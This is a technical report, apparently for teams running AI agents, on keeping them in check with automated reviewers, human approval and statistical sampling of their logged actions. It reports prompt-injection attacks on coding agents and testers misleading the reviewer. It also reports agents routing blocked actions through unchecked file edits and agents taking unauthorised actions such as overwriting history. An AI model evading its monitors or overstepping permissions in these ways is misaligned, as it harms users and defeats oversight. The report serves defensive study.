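| Source | Harmful cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 dangerous commands also shown to paid testers | 11% |
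| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| AmPermBench | 142 unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |

Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains few dangerous actions. Testers trying to break the automated reviewer found ways to mislead it into approving commands. In an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs attacked coding agents with 72 hidden-instruction scenarios, ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the automated reviewer. The reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%, well short of the 99.3% it stopped in OpenAI's synthetic test. The two tests used different attacks, Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

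Anthropic's 17% is based on only 52 real mistakes by its agents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user who made the request can easily settle such a case, but a central reviewer may have no more information about the user's intentions than the classifier had.

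AmPermBench is an independent test made up almost entirely of cases like these. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up branches. The purpose of each request was clear, but the exact target, the extent or the risk was not. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system stopped 27 unauthorised actions and let 115 through.

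The miss rate was high partly because the classifier never checked many of the actions. Claude Code automatically allows edits to files inside the project, and 93 of the 253 actions were edits of this kind. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Of the 115 misses, 51 bypassed the classifier and it approved the other 64, according to the two sources' combined figures. The classifier approved 70% of the unauthorised actions it checked and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

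Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous. The test also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's files and the destinations of uploads. Neither figure is a good estimate for another company, because its agents will receive a mix of clear and ambiguous requests. A holding rule should at least cover every route to the same result. If deleting a job needs approval, editing the file that lists the jobs should need it too.

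The text of a command doesn't always show the harm it can do. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, an automated reviewer that runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, then judges a short report of what the command changed, read or tried to send. If Caper blocks the command, it restores the earlier state.

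Agents supervised by Caper caused harm in 6.7% of 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. In another 102 tasks, built for the study, a harmless-looking command ran a harmful tool. Agents caused harm in 7.8% of these tasks under Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% under the other systems. Each task also had a safe version with the same command and a harmless tool, and Caper wrongly blocked only 1% of these. Reviewers that read only the text could not tell the harmful and safe versions apart.

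Wu and colleagues ran each system once per task and designed the second benchmark themselves, so other tests may show a smaller advantage. Their method also works only for changes that software can undo. It can't undo a payment or a sent email, so these actions remain stronger candidates for human approval than changes to local files.

As described earlier, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions with automated review and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The difference may only reflect how often Anthropic's safety systems flag each kind of session. Suppose each approval method had 60 harmful sessions out of 10,000, all flagged. If the systems flagged 2,500 sessions in total with automated review and 952 with manual approval, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3% even though the two methods were equally safe. Users also chose their approval method, and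 may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that automated review prevents more harm.

### What a second reviewer adds

If an automated reviewer misses 11% of harmful actions and people miss 86%, 9.5% would pass both only if the two make their mistakes independently. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides enough data to check whether they do. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 800 that people approved, and people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtracting these from the totals gives the number that both caught and the number that both missed.

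| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone misses 116 dangerous commands, or 11.0%. If a person also checks everything the classifier allows, the number missed falls only to 110, or 10.4%. If people's mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands instead of 6. People caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, probably because both did better on the more obvious dangers.

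These reviewers added very little, but they were testers busy with another task, and trained staff might do better. For a team that works behind an automated reviewer, the relevant d is the one for actions that the automated reviewer allows, which can be much lower than d for harmful actions in general.

The result also depends on who has the final say. If the same testers could overrule the classifier's blocks, only the 137 commands that both rejected would be stopped, and 916 would pass. Asking a person to reconsider blocked actions can rescue useful work, but it cannot catch any more harm. Claude Code similarly returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. When an action could cause serious harm, it is safer to let people overrule a block only with a written reason or a second person's agreement.

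A company that wants people to catch more harm has to show them actions that the automated reviewer would allow, and it can pick the doubtful ones. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower check then reconsiders the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The company could send people the actions that the filter flags but the slower check clears. If its 7,200 daily requests resembled Anthropic's traffic, about 580 harmless actions a day would fall into this group, close to its limit of 600.

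If d were 50% on these actions, the overall miss rate would fall from 17% to about 12%. If d were 5%, as it was for the commands that Anthropic's classifier allowed, the miss rate would fall only to 16.5%, a very small gain for nearly 20 hours of review a day. The company should therefore run its seeded test actions through the automated reviewer first and measure d on the ones that pass. If the automated reviewer misses 11% of them, the company would need about 880 test actions to get 97 that pass, enough to estimate d with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Human reviewers would have to check only those 97.

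## Sampling the actions that ran without approval

Each working day, the invented company's reviewers check a random sample of 360 actions that ran without approval, which adds up to 3,600 from a ten-day lot of roughly a million. Under a sampling plan (n, c), the company accepts the lot if at most c of the n sampled actions are harmful.

The calculations hold only if every action in the lot has the same chance of selection. The US Atomic Energy Commission warns inspectors not to take the whole sample from the top layer of a stack. The equivalent mistake with agent logs would be to check the first few actions of each session, or the ones that are quickest to read. Software should pick the sample with random numbers after the actions have run.

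### The probability of accepting a lot

Suppose that a share p of the lot is harmful and, for now, that reviewers make no mistakes. The chance that x particular actions in the sample are harmful and the other n − x are harmless is p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x). Those x actions could be any of the n, and there are n! / (x! (n − x)!) ways to choose them. Multiplying the two gives the binomial distribution, the probability of exactly x harmful actions. The company accepts the lot if x is anywhere from 0 to c, so the probability of acceptance is

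P_a = Σ [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x), summed from x = 0 to c

If c is 0, every sampled action has to be harmless, and the formula shrinks to

P_a = (1 − p)^n

When n is large and p is small, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and is easier to work with:

P_a ≈ e^(−np) × Σ (np)^x / x!, summed from x = 0 to c

The approximation works because (1 − p)^n is then close to e^(−np), and n! / (n − x)! is close to n^x. It depends on n and p only through np, the average number of harmful actions in the sample. To detect a rate half as high, a company therefore needs a sample twice as large.

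A graph of P_a against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve, or OC curve. It starts at 100%, for a lot with no harmful actions, and falls as p rises. Only a faultless check of every action would produce the ideal curve, which stays at 100% up to the company's limit and then drops straight to zero. According to the US Atomic Energy Commission, a larger n makes the curve steeper, so the plan separates good lots from bad ones more sharply, while a larger c moves it to the right, so a lot with any given rate is more likely to pass.

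### Choosing n and c

A planner fixes the curve by choosing two points on it. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* writes them as a pair of equations:

P_a = 1 − α when p = p1

P_a = β when p = p2

The equations have no simple solution, and since n and c must be whole numbers, a plan can usually match the two target risks only approximately. *Visualising and Assessing Acceptance Sampling Plans* (Kiermeier, 2008) describes software that finds a plan by trial and error, starting with n = 1 and raising n until neither risk is above its target.

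For serious harm, the company had in mind an acceptable rate p1 of 0.01% and a limit rate p2 of 0.05%. That limit turns out to be expensive to check, so it is easier to begin with a looser p2 of 0.1% and a consumer's risk β of 5%. With c = 0, the sample size comes from setting (1 − 0.001)^n equal to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The company can check 2,995 actions in a little over eight working days. But one harmful action in the sample is enough to reject the lot, so the plan would reject 26% of lots from agents that take harmful actions at the acceptable rate of 0.01%. A higher c makes these rejections less likely but requires a larger sample.

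| Harmful actions allowed (c) | Sample size n for β = 5% at 0.1% | Chance of rejecting a lot at 0.01% | Working days at 360 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 26% | 8 |
| 1 | 4,744 | 8% | 13 |
| 2 | 6,296 | 3% | 17 |
| 3 | 7,754 | 0.8% | 22 |

The customary producer's risk is 5%, and c = 2 is the smallest value that meets it. The sample size of 6,296 comes from the Poisson approximation, and the exact binomial figure is 6,294.

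Suppose the agents stay at the acceptable rate all year and each halt costs $150,000, as before. With c = 0 and 25 ten-day lots, the company would halt its agents unnecessarily six or seven times, at a cost of nearly $1 million. With c = 2, it would do so about once in three years. The daily review work is the same under both plans, but a decision takes 17 or 18 days with c = 2 instead of ten. If the agents were at the limit rate, they would commit about 750 additional serious harmful actions in the extra time.

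The two OC curves meet at the limit rate and differ below it.

| True harmful-action rate | Chance of acceptance, n = 2,995 and c = 0 | Chance of acceptance, n = 6,296 and c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

A lot at 0.05%, the limit the company originally wanted, would pass the second plan 39% of the time. To bring that down to 5% while keeping the producer's risk below 5%, the company would have to check about 18,300 actions and allow four harmful ones, which would take 51 working days. For minor harm, where both rates are ten times as high, it would have to check about 1,830 actions, again allowing four harmful ones, which would take five days. The company can apply both plans to the same sampled actions, because a reviewer who checks an action for minor harm also checks it for serious harm.

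All of these are single sampling plans, which fix the sample size n in advance. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2026) instead describes a method that adjusts the amount of auditing as results arrive.

### Why the sample hardly grows with volume

These formulas do not include the number of actions in the lot, N, because a randomly chosen action has the same chance p of being harmful whether the lot contains a hundred thousand actions or a hundred million. They are slightly wrong for a finite lot, since each action a reviewer removes changes the mix of those that remain, but the error is noticeable only when the sample is a large part of the lot. With c = 0, p2 = 0.1% and β = 5%, the exact sample sizes are about 2,590 for a lot of 10,000 actions, 2,990 for a lot of a million and 2,995 for a lot of a hundred million.

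Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use the same fact to check whether a company that sells access to a language model is running the model it advertises. They assume that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests. In their example, the test detects only 1% of the cheating it examines, so each audited request has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An auditor must then audit about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of catching the company, even if it serves billions a day.

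The failure rate that a company wants to detect matters far more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes spot checks of whether staff understand research done by AI, calculates that 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the audits would fail. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the same confidence would take about 4,600 audits. When failures are uncommon, the paper therefore recommends looking for signs of risk as well as sampling at random.

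If the company's traffic grew tenfold, the same reviewers could therefore sample it with the same two risks, although each accepted lot could contain ten times as many harmful actions. Splitting the traffic into more lots would require more checks, because each lot needs its own sample. Deciding separately about each of 100 agents would take about 299,500 checks instead of 2,995.

The formula for c = 0 also gives an upper limit on the rate of harmful actions when a sample is clean. If reviewers who make no mistakes find nothing harmful in n actions, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For a sample of 3,600, this limit is 0.083%. For small samples it is very high. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of AI agents on business tasks such as correcting the price in a contract. In many tasks, agents did no damage in eight runs, but the upper end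 of the 95% interval for the damage rate was still 37%. For tasks with no damage in 16 runs, it was 21%. In another task, agents did damage in 4 of 32 runs. If that is the true rate, eight runs would show no damage about a third of the time.

### Correcting for harm that reviewers miss

If reviewers have a detection probability d and a false-alarm probability e, the share of sampled actions that they call harmful, or the apparent rate, is

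q = pd + (1 − p)e

To correct a sampling plan, the company replaces p with q in the formula for P_a. Collins, Case and Bennett studied the effect of these errors on single sampling plans in 1973, but it is still common to assume perfect inspection. Genta, Galetto and Franceschini (2020), in *Inspection procedures in manufacturing processes*, reviewed 66 papers and found that some authors had assumed that inspectors make no errors.

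Misses alone make a plan too lenient. If e is 0 and d is 50%, a lot at the limit rate of 0.1% looks like one at 0.05%, so the company would accept it 22% of the time instead of 5% unless it checked more actions.

| Detection probability d | Chance of accepting a lot at 0.1%, n = 2,995 and c = 0 | Sample size n needed for 5% | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 2,995 | 8 |
| 80% | 9% | 3,744 | 10 |
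| 50% | 22% | 5,990 | 17 |
| 13.6% | 67% | about 22,030 | 61 |

The last row uses the detection probability from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. If the company's reviewers were no better than those testers and the company used the uncorrected plan, two-thirds of lots at the limit rate would pass. The required sample is roughly inversely proportional to the detection probability, d. Training or a better screen that raised d from 50% to 80% would save about 2,250 checks per lot, as long as each check took no longer.

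The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of d. In the earlier example, seeded tests gave an estimate of 50%, give or take 5 percentage points. A cautious planner would use 45%, which raises the sample from 5,990 to about 6,660.

The estimate of d must also use the same unit as the sample. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored agents in live customer transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. The study concludes that a finding rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. That is right for this judge, because nobody had measured what share of individual defective replies it caught. If d were reliably estimated at 20% for individual actions and there were no false alarms, a sample of about 15,000 in which the judge flagged nothing would still give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of actions were harmful.

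### Why every finding needs a second check

False alarms have the opposite effect, which is usually much larger when harm is rare. Kotz, Johnson and Rodriguez (1983), in *Inspection Errors in Link Sampling*, calculated both effects for a lot of 100 items, five of them defective. An inspector checks 20 items and accepts the lot immediately if at most one seems defective. A perfect inspector would accept it 74% of the time. An inspector who missed a quarter of the defects would accept it 84% of the time, and one who found every defect but condemned 10% of the good items would accept it only 18% of the time. Plans with c = 0 are especially sensitive to inspection errors. Chattinnawat (2013), in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, found that even a 1% rate of each kind of error sharply reduces the chance of acceptance.

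Suppose the company's reviewers have a d of 50% and an e of 1%, and the true harmful-action rate is 0.1%. The apparent rate is then 1.05%, and harmful actions contribute only 0.05 percentage points of it. Under the plan with n = 2,995 and c = 0, the company would reject practically every lot, including lots with no harmful actions.

Raising c does not solve the problem. The apparent rate would be 1.005% in a lot at the acceptable rate of 0.01%, and 1.049% in a lot at the limit rate. To tell these lots apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the company would need to sample about 570,000 actions, which would take its reviewers more than six years.

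It might seem better to subtract the false alarms. Solving the formula for the apparent rate gives an estimate of the true one:

p = (q − e) / (d − e)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. If reviewers flag 38 of 3,600 actions, q is 1.056%. The estimate is then 0.11% if e is exactly 1%, 0.32% if e is 0.9%, and below zero if e is 1.1%. The company would have to check about 38,000 harmless actions to measure e to within a tenth of a percentage point, and the estimate could still be anywhere from below zero to 0.32%.

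Researchers in other fields have met the same problem. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses software to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, warns that when about one report in a thousand is a true case, false positives outnumber true cases unless specificity is near perfect (e is very low). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate also becomes unstable when d − e is small, meaning that the judge flags bad answers only slightly more often than good ones.

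The practical solution is for a second person to check every finding before it counts towards c. At 15 minutes each, 38 findings take 9.5 hours, compared with 120 hours for the original sample. The second reviewer should find out what the action did, for example by checking whether a deleted file was temporary or by asking the user whether they requested the deletion.

This check has to be much more accurate than the first. If the second reviewer wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, the combined false-alarm probability is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which equals the acceptable rate for serious harm. With n = 2,995 and c = 0, a lot with no harmful actions would still fail 26% of the time. If the second reviewer wrongly confirms only one in 1,000, the lot would fail 3% of the time. The second check cannot recover harm that the first reviewer missed, and it may wrongly dismiss a few genuine findings.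 If the second reviewer recognises 95% of the genuine findings, the combined d falls from 50% to 47.5%, and the sample has to grow by about 5%.

### Several reviewers for each action

The company could instead have several people check every sampled action. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) compared two ways of combining five inspectors' verdicts on clothing. When the majority decided, the OC curve stayed close to the ideal one, even though individual inspectors missed between 5.5% and 44.5% of defects. When a garment passed only if all five approved it, the inspectors' false alarms added up and even good lots usually failed.

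Majority voting worked in that example because every inspector caught more than half of the defects, which reviewers of agent actions may not do. If three reviewers each have a d of 50% and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them also catches 50%, but this takes three times as many reviews. If each has a d of 13.6%, the majority catches only 5%.

If an action counted as a finding whenever at least one of the three reviewers flagged it, d would rise from 50% to 87.5%, and the second check could remove the additional false alarms. But the company would still need to sample about 3,420 actions, which would take 10,270 reviews, compared with 5,990 if one reviewer checked each action. A second review of the same action partly repeats the first, so it adds less information than a review of a new action. Maisano and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors may also tend to miss the same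 flaws, which would further reduce the benefit of adding reviewers. For estimating a rate, it is more efficient to spread reviewers over as many actions as possible and have a second person check only the findings.

### What rejecting a lot means

A factory can return a rejected batch of parts to the supplier, but the actions in a rejected lot have already run. The US Atomic Energy Commission describes "accepted" and "rejected" as statistical decisions, which do not by themselves determine what happens to the lot. This distinction is especially important when c is 0. One confirmed harmful action in a sample of 2,995 gives an estimated rate of about 0.03%, but the 95% interval runs from less than 0.001% to 0.19%, so the lot may be well within the acceptable rate or well above the limit. Rejection means that the company cannot rule out a rate above its limit, and its response has to make sense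 in both cases.

Pausing the agents is the fastest response and the only one that immediately stops every kind of further harm. The pause should cover all the agents that share the likely cause, such as a model version or a set of permissions. If every finding involves the same tool, the company can withdraw that tool and let the agents continue with other work, which costs much less than the $150,000 for a full halt.

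A milder response is to hold more actions for approval. If the harmful actions were of a kind that occurs 200 times a day, the company would need about one more reviewer to hold them all. Without one, it would have to cut the daily sample from 360 to 160 just after finding harmful actions, and a sample of 2,995 would take 19 working days instead of eight.

As soon as a second reviewer confirms a finding, someone should undo the harm, for example by restoring deleted rows or canceling a leaked password, without waiting to learn whether the lot passes. Delay makes the harm harder to undo because later actions may build on the harmful one. If an agent entered a wrong price ten days ago, other agents may have sent hundreds of invoices with that price.

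The sample contains only about 0.3% of the lot, so most of the harmful actions in the lot remain unknown. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the traditional remedy for office records, which is to inspect every item from the period and redo the faulty ones. For a million agent actions at two minutes each, inspection would take about 33,000 hours. The company can narrow the search by starting with actions that resemble the confirmed findings, such as everything the same agent did with the same tool.

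Software can search the rest of the lot much more cheaply. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) includes a trial audit of completed agent actions that cost about $0.0028 per action, or $2,800 for a million. The audit reconstructs the circumstances of each action, because sending a promotional email to a marketing platform is harmless unless the draft contains, say, internal prices. It then replays the flagged actions in a sandbox to see whether they would break a rule. If a similar audit wrongly flagged 0.4% of the company's actions, reviewers would have 4,000 false alarms to check, or about 133 hours of work. The automated reviewer that originally allowed the actions would probably repeat its mistakes, so the company would need a different one for the audit, or at least one with more information.

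### Average outgoing quality

Suppose that a company inspects every action in each rejected lot and undoes all the harm it finds. The harm that remains is then in the unsampled part of the accepted lots. Averaged over all lots, accepted and rejected, the remaining rate is the average outgoing quality:

AOQ = P_a × p × (N − n) / N

NIST also gives a formula for the average number of items that inspectors must check per lot, which includes the full inspection of rejected lots:

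ATI = n + (1 − P_a)(N − n)

The table applies both formulas to a lot of a million actions, with n = 2,995, c = 0 and perfect reviewers.

| Harmful-action rate before inspection | Rate afterwards (AOQ) | Average number of actions checked per lot (ATI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.007% | 261,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.012% | 594,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 950,000 |

The remaining rate is low when the agents do little harm, and low again when they do a lot, because the company then rejects and cleans up nearly every lot. The highest remaining rate, which quality engineers call the average outgoing quality limit, is about 0.012%. A factory can guarantee this limit to its customers, but the invented company has too few reviewers to do so. Even at the acceptable rate, they would have to check an average of 261,000 actions per lot. This would take about 8,700 hours, but five reviewers work only 400 hours in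 ten days.

The formula also fails if reviewers miss harm or cannot undo it. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a Virginia Tech dissertation, derives versions of AOQ and ATI for inspectors who make mistakes. A simple version for agents needs one more quantity, u, the share of the harm found that someone can completely undo. If there are no false alarms, the rate that remains is

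p × (1 − u × d × ATI / N)

When u and d are both 1, this is the same as the original formula. Suppose that reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they check and can undo half of those. For a lot at 0.1%, P_a rises to 22%, so the company inspects an average of 78% of the actions. The rate falls from 0.1% to only 0.08%, compared with 0.005% in the table. For harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked customer list, u is 0 and the rate stays at p no matter how many actions the company inspects. Rejecting the lot can then reduce harm only in later lots.

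## Sampling a continuous stream and reacting to what is found

A fixed sampling plan produces a result only when the whole sample has been checked. The invented company needs more than eight working days to check 2,995 actions, and its agents take over 800,000 more in that time. Factories with assembly lines had the same problem, because continuous production has no natural batches to sample. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan in which inspectors respond to each result as it comes in.

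### Dodge's continuous plan

Dodge's plan, known as CSP-1, alternates between full inspection and sampling. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives its two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction f of the items. As soon as one of them is defective, return to step 1.

For AI agents, full inspection means holding every action for approval, and sampling means letting actions run and checking a few afterwards.

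The average share of actions that reviewers inspect, F, depends on how long each step lasts. Suppose that every action has the same independent chance p of being harmful and that reviewers make no mistakes. During full inspection, each attempt to get i harmless actions in a row succeeds with probability (1 − p)^i. Reviewers therefore need 1/(1 − p)^i attempts on average, and every attempt but the last ends with a harmful action. Since one action in 1/p is harmful, the average length of full inspection is

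u = (1/p) × [1/(1 − p)^i − 1]

During sampling, each action has a chance f × p of being both harmful and in the sample. Sampling therefore lasts v = 1/(fp) actions on average, of which reviewers check fv, or 1/p. Dividing the actions inspected by all actions gives

F = (u + fv) / (u + v) = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

If someone stops or undoes every harmful action that reviewers find, the remaining rate of harmful actions is p(1 − F). The invented company samples 360 of the 99,400 actions a day that run without approval, so f is 0.36%. The table uses this value of f and sets i to 3,400.

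| Harmful-action rate p | Share inspected F | Rate that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.010% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 0.049% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.090% |
| 0.13% | 23% | 0.100% |
| 0.2% | 77% | 0.047% |
| 0.5% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 |

The rate of harm remaining after inspection never rises above 0.1%, because worse agents trigger full inspection more often, and full inspection removes the harm. Dodge chose i and f to cap the rate in this way.

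His ceiling assumes that p stays constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a ceiling exists even without this assumption, but that it is a different one. Its value is

(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i)

For the company this is 7.5%, or 75 times as high. The worst case is an agent that behaves perfectly during full inspection and takes only harmful actions during sampling. On average, 275 harmful actions would pass before reviewers caught one, and reviewers would then return to sampling after 3,400 harmless actions. Hryniewicz considers a sudden drop after a period of good quality much more realistic.

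In 1945, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz designed a plan that keeps a low limit on the average remaining defect rate however p varies. The plan divides the stream into large groups. Once reviewers find a set number of defects in a group, they inspect everything left in it. If the company used ten-day groups and switched to full inspection at the third harmful action found, the average remaining rate could not exceed 0.083%. But reviewers could then have to inspect hundreds of thousands of actions.

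### Two reasons the ceiling fails for agents

Both plans require enough inspectors to check every item at short notice. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), which preserves an older American military standard, makes this a condition of use. It also restricts the flow of product until the inspectors are ready to start.

The company's agents take 12,500 actions an hour, and its reviewers can check 150. During full inspection, the agents would have to pause or slow to about 1% of their normal speed. Even if every action were harmless, reviewers would need 23 hours to clear 3,400 actions, which the agents normally take in 16 minutes. At a harmful-action rate of 0.1%, an average spell of full inspection would cover 29,000 actions and last 24 working days. The sampling between two such spells would last less than three days.

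ASTM sets a limit on how many items inspectors may check in a single period of full inspection before the supplier has to correct the process. Hryniewicz goes further and says a process stuck in full inspection should stop until someone finds and removes the cause. The company would reach that point almost every time, so it may as well pause the affected agents or withdraw the tool involved as soon as it decides to react.

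The second problem is missed harm. If reviewers have a detection probability d, they catch only a share d of the harmful actions they inspect, and the remaining rate is

p(1 − dF)

The company now calculates F using pd instead of p, because reviewers react only to harm they recognise. Since F cannot exceed 1, the remaining rate is at least p(1 − d). If d is 80%, agents with a harmful-action rate of 1% would leave a rate of at least 0.2%, and agents at 5% would leave at least 1%. The 0.1% ceiling no longer holds, and the remaining rate can rise as high as 20% if every action is harmful.

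To guard against poor inspection, ASTM has a second inspector sample the items that the first inspectors passed. If this inspector finds a defect, the count of i starts again, and after a second defect the customer may stop accepting the product. Like seeded test actions, this check can show that d is low, but it does not restore the ceiling.

False alarms cause the opposite problem, as they do in a fixed plan. If reviewers wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions and nobody checked their findings, the agents would almost never leave full inspection.

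### How much harm passes before the first catch

A more useful question for the company is how many harmful actions its agents will take before reviewers catch one. Each harmful action that runs has a chance f of being in the sample and a chance d of being recognised there, so the chance of a catch is fd. Let M be the average number of harmful actions up to and including the first one caught. The first harmful action always counts, and with probability 1 − fd the wait then starts again:

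M = 1 + (1 − fd) × M, which gives M = 1/(fd)

The formula does not include the harmful-action rate p. Agents that do harm more often are caught sooner, but they do the same amount of harm before they are first caught.

With f at 0.36% and d at 80%, M is about 345. The table shows how M changes with d and how long the company would wait if its agents took 100 harmful actions a day.

| Detection probability d | Harmful actions up to the first catch | Working days |
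|---|---|---|
| 100% | 276 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 345 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 552 | 5.5 |
| 13.6% | about 2,030 | 20 |

These are averages, and the spread is wide. With d at 80%, the first catch comes within 239 harmful actions half the time, but one time in 20 it takes more than 1,030.

The size of the stream matters here, although it hardly affects how well a sample measures a rate. If the company's traffic doubled and its reviewers still sampled 360 actions a day, f would halve and M would rise to 690. Bringing M down to 10 would require sampling one action in eight, which would take about 52 people working without a pause.

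Harm also continues while a sampled action waits for review. If agents suddenly began taking 1,000 harmful actions a day, the first 345 would occur in under three hours. A team that checked each day's sample the next day would let about 1,000 more pass. For a fault that spreads quickly, checking the sample promptly can therefore prevent more harm than enlarging it.

### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

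At a steady rate of 0.1%, the company would catch a harmful action every few days, so a single catch does not mean that anything has changed. CSP-1 would still return to full inspection after each one. A later version, CSP-2, does so only if a second defect is found within a set number of sampled items. ASTM recommends CSP-2 where an inspection crew needs advance warning, but forbids it for critical defects because even one is serious enough to act on.

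Detecting change is also the main economic reason to sample. Hryniewicz reports a proof that if the defect rate never changes, the cheapest policy is to inspect either everything or nothing. For example, if a review costs $1 and catching a harmful action saves $500, inspecting everything is cheaper than inspecting nothing only when more than 0.2% of actions are harmful. Sampling is worthwhile when the rate may cross that threshold.

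The best-known rules for reacting to change come from MIL-STD-105D, an American military standard from 1963 for goods that arrive in lots. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, summarise them:

- Inspection starts at the normal level. If two of the last five lots fail, it becomes tightened, which usually means the same sample size but fewer permitted defects.
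- Five accepted lots in a row bring back normal inspection. If tightened inspection lasts for ten lots in a row, sampling must stop altogether.
- After ten accepted lots in a row with few defects in total, inspectors may switch to reduced inspection, with a much smaller sample. Production must also be continuous, and the responsible authority has to agree.

The ISO 2859 international standards use the same three levels. Brown and Rutemiller calculated the long-run effect of the military rules when the defect rate is constant. The table gives their results for one plan, with an acceptable quality level of 1% and a sample of 80 items under normal inspection.

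| Defect rate | Average sample per lot | Lots rejected | Average number of lots before sampling must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38 | 0.2% | 664,173 |
| 1% | 65 | 4% | 661 |
| 1.5% | 79 | 17% | 59 |
| 2% | 80 | 33% | 25 |
| 4% | 80 | 78% | 13 |

The rules halve the work for a good supplier and stop a bad one within relatively few lots. However, if each lot covers ten days, 25 lots would take the company a year.

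Daily lots are faster. Suppose the company checks 360 actions a day for serious harm and rejects any day with a harmful action in the sample. At the limit rate of 0.1%, a five-day period would contain at least two rejected days 48% of the time, compared with 1.2% at the acceptable rate of 0.01%. Because this plan already permits no harmful actions in the sample, the company could tighten it only by taking a larger sample, holding more actions or giving the agents fewer permissions.

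For agents, a model update should end reduced inspection, just as it starts a new lot. ASTM's continuous plans similarly require a return to full inspection after an innovation in the production process or a significant change in materials.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald also devised the sequential probability ratio test, which has no fixed sample size. After every sampled action, it compares how well two rates explain the results so far. Suppose the company uses an acceptable rate p1 of 0.01% and a limit rate p2 of 0.1%. The test keeps a ratio that starts at 1. A harmful action is ten times as likely at the limit rate as at the acceptable rate, so each one multiplies the ratio by 10. A harmless action is slightly less likely at the limit rate, so each one multiplies it by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991.

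The company rejects if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts if it falls to β/(1 − α). With a producer's risk α and a consumer's risk β of 5% each, these thresholds are 19 and 1/19. If reviewers find nothing harmful, the company accepts after about 3,270 actions, and each harmful action they find postpones acceptance by about 2,560 actions. The company rejects if reviewers find a second harmful action within about the first 1,840 actions, or a third within about the first 4,400.

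| | Fixed plan (n = 6,296, c = 2) | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| Average actions checked at 0.01% | 6,296 | about 4,200 |
| Average actions checked at 0.1% | 6,296 | about 2,500 |
| Chance of rejecting at 0.01% | 3% | 2% |
| Chance of accepting at 0.1% | 5% | 5% |

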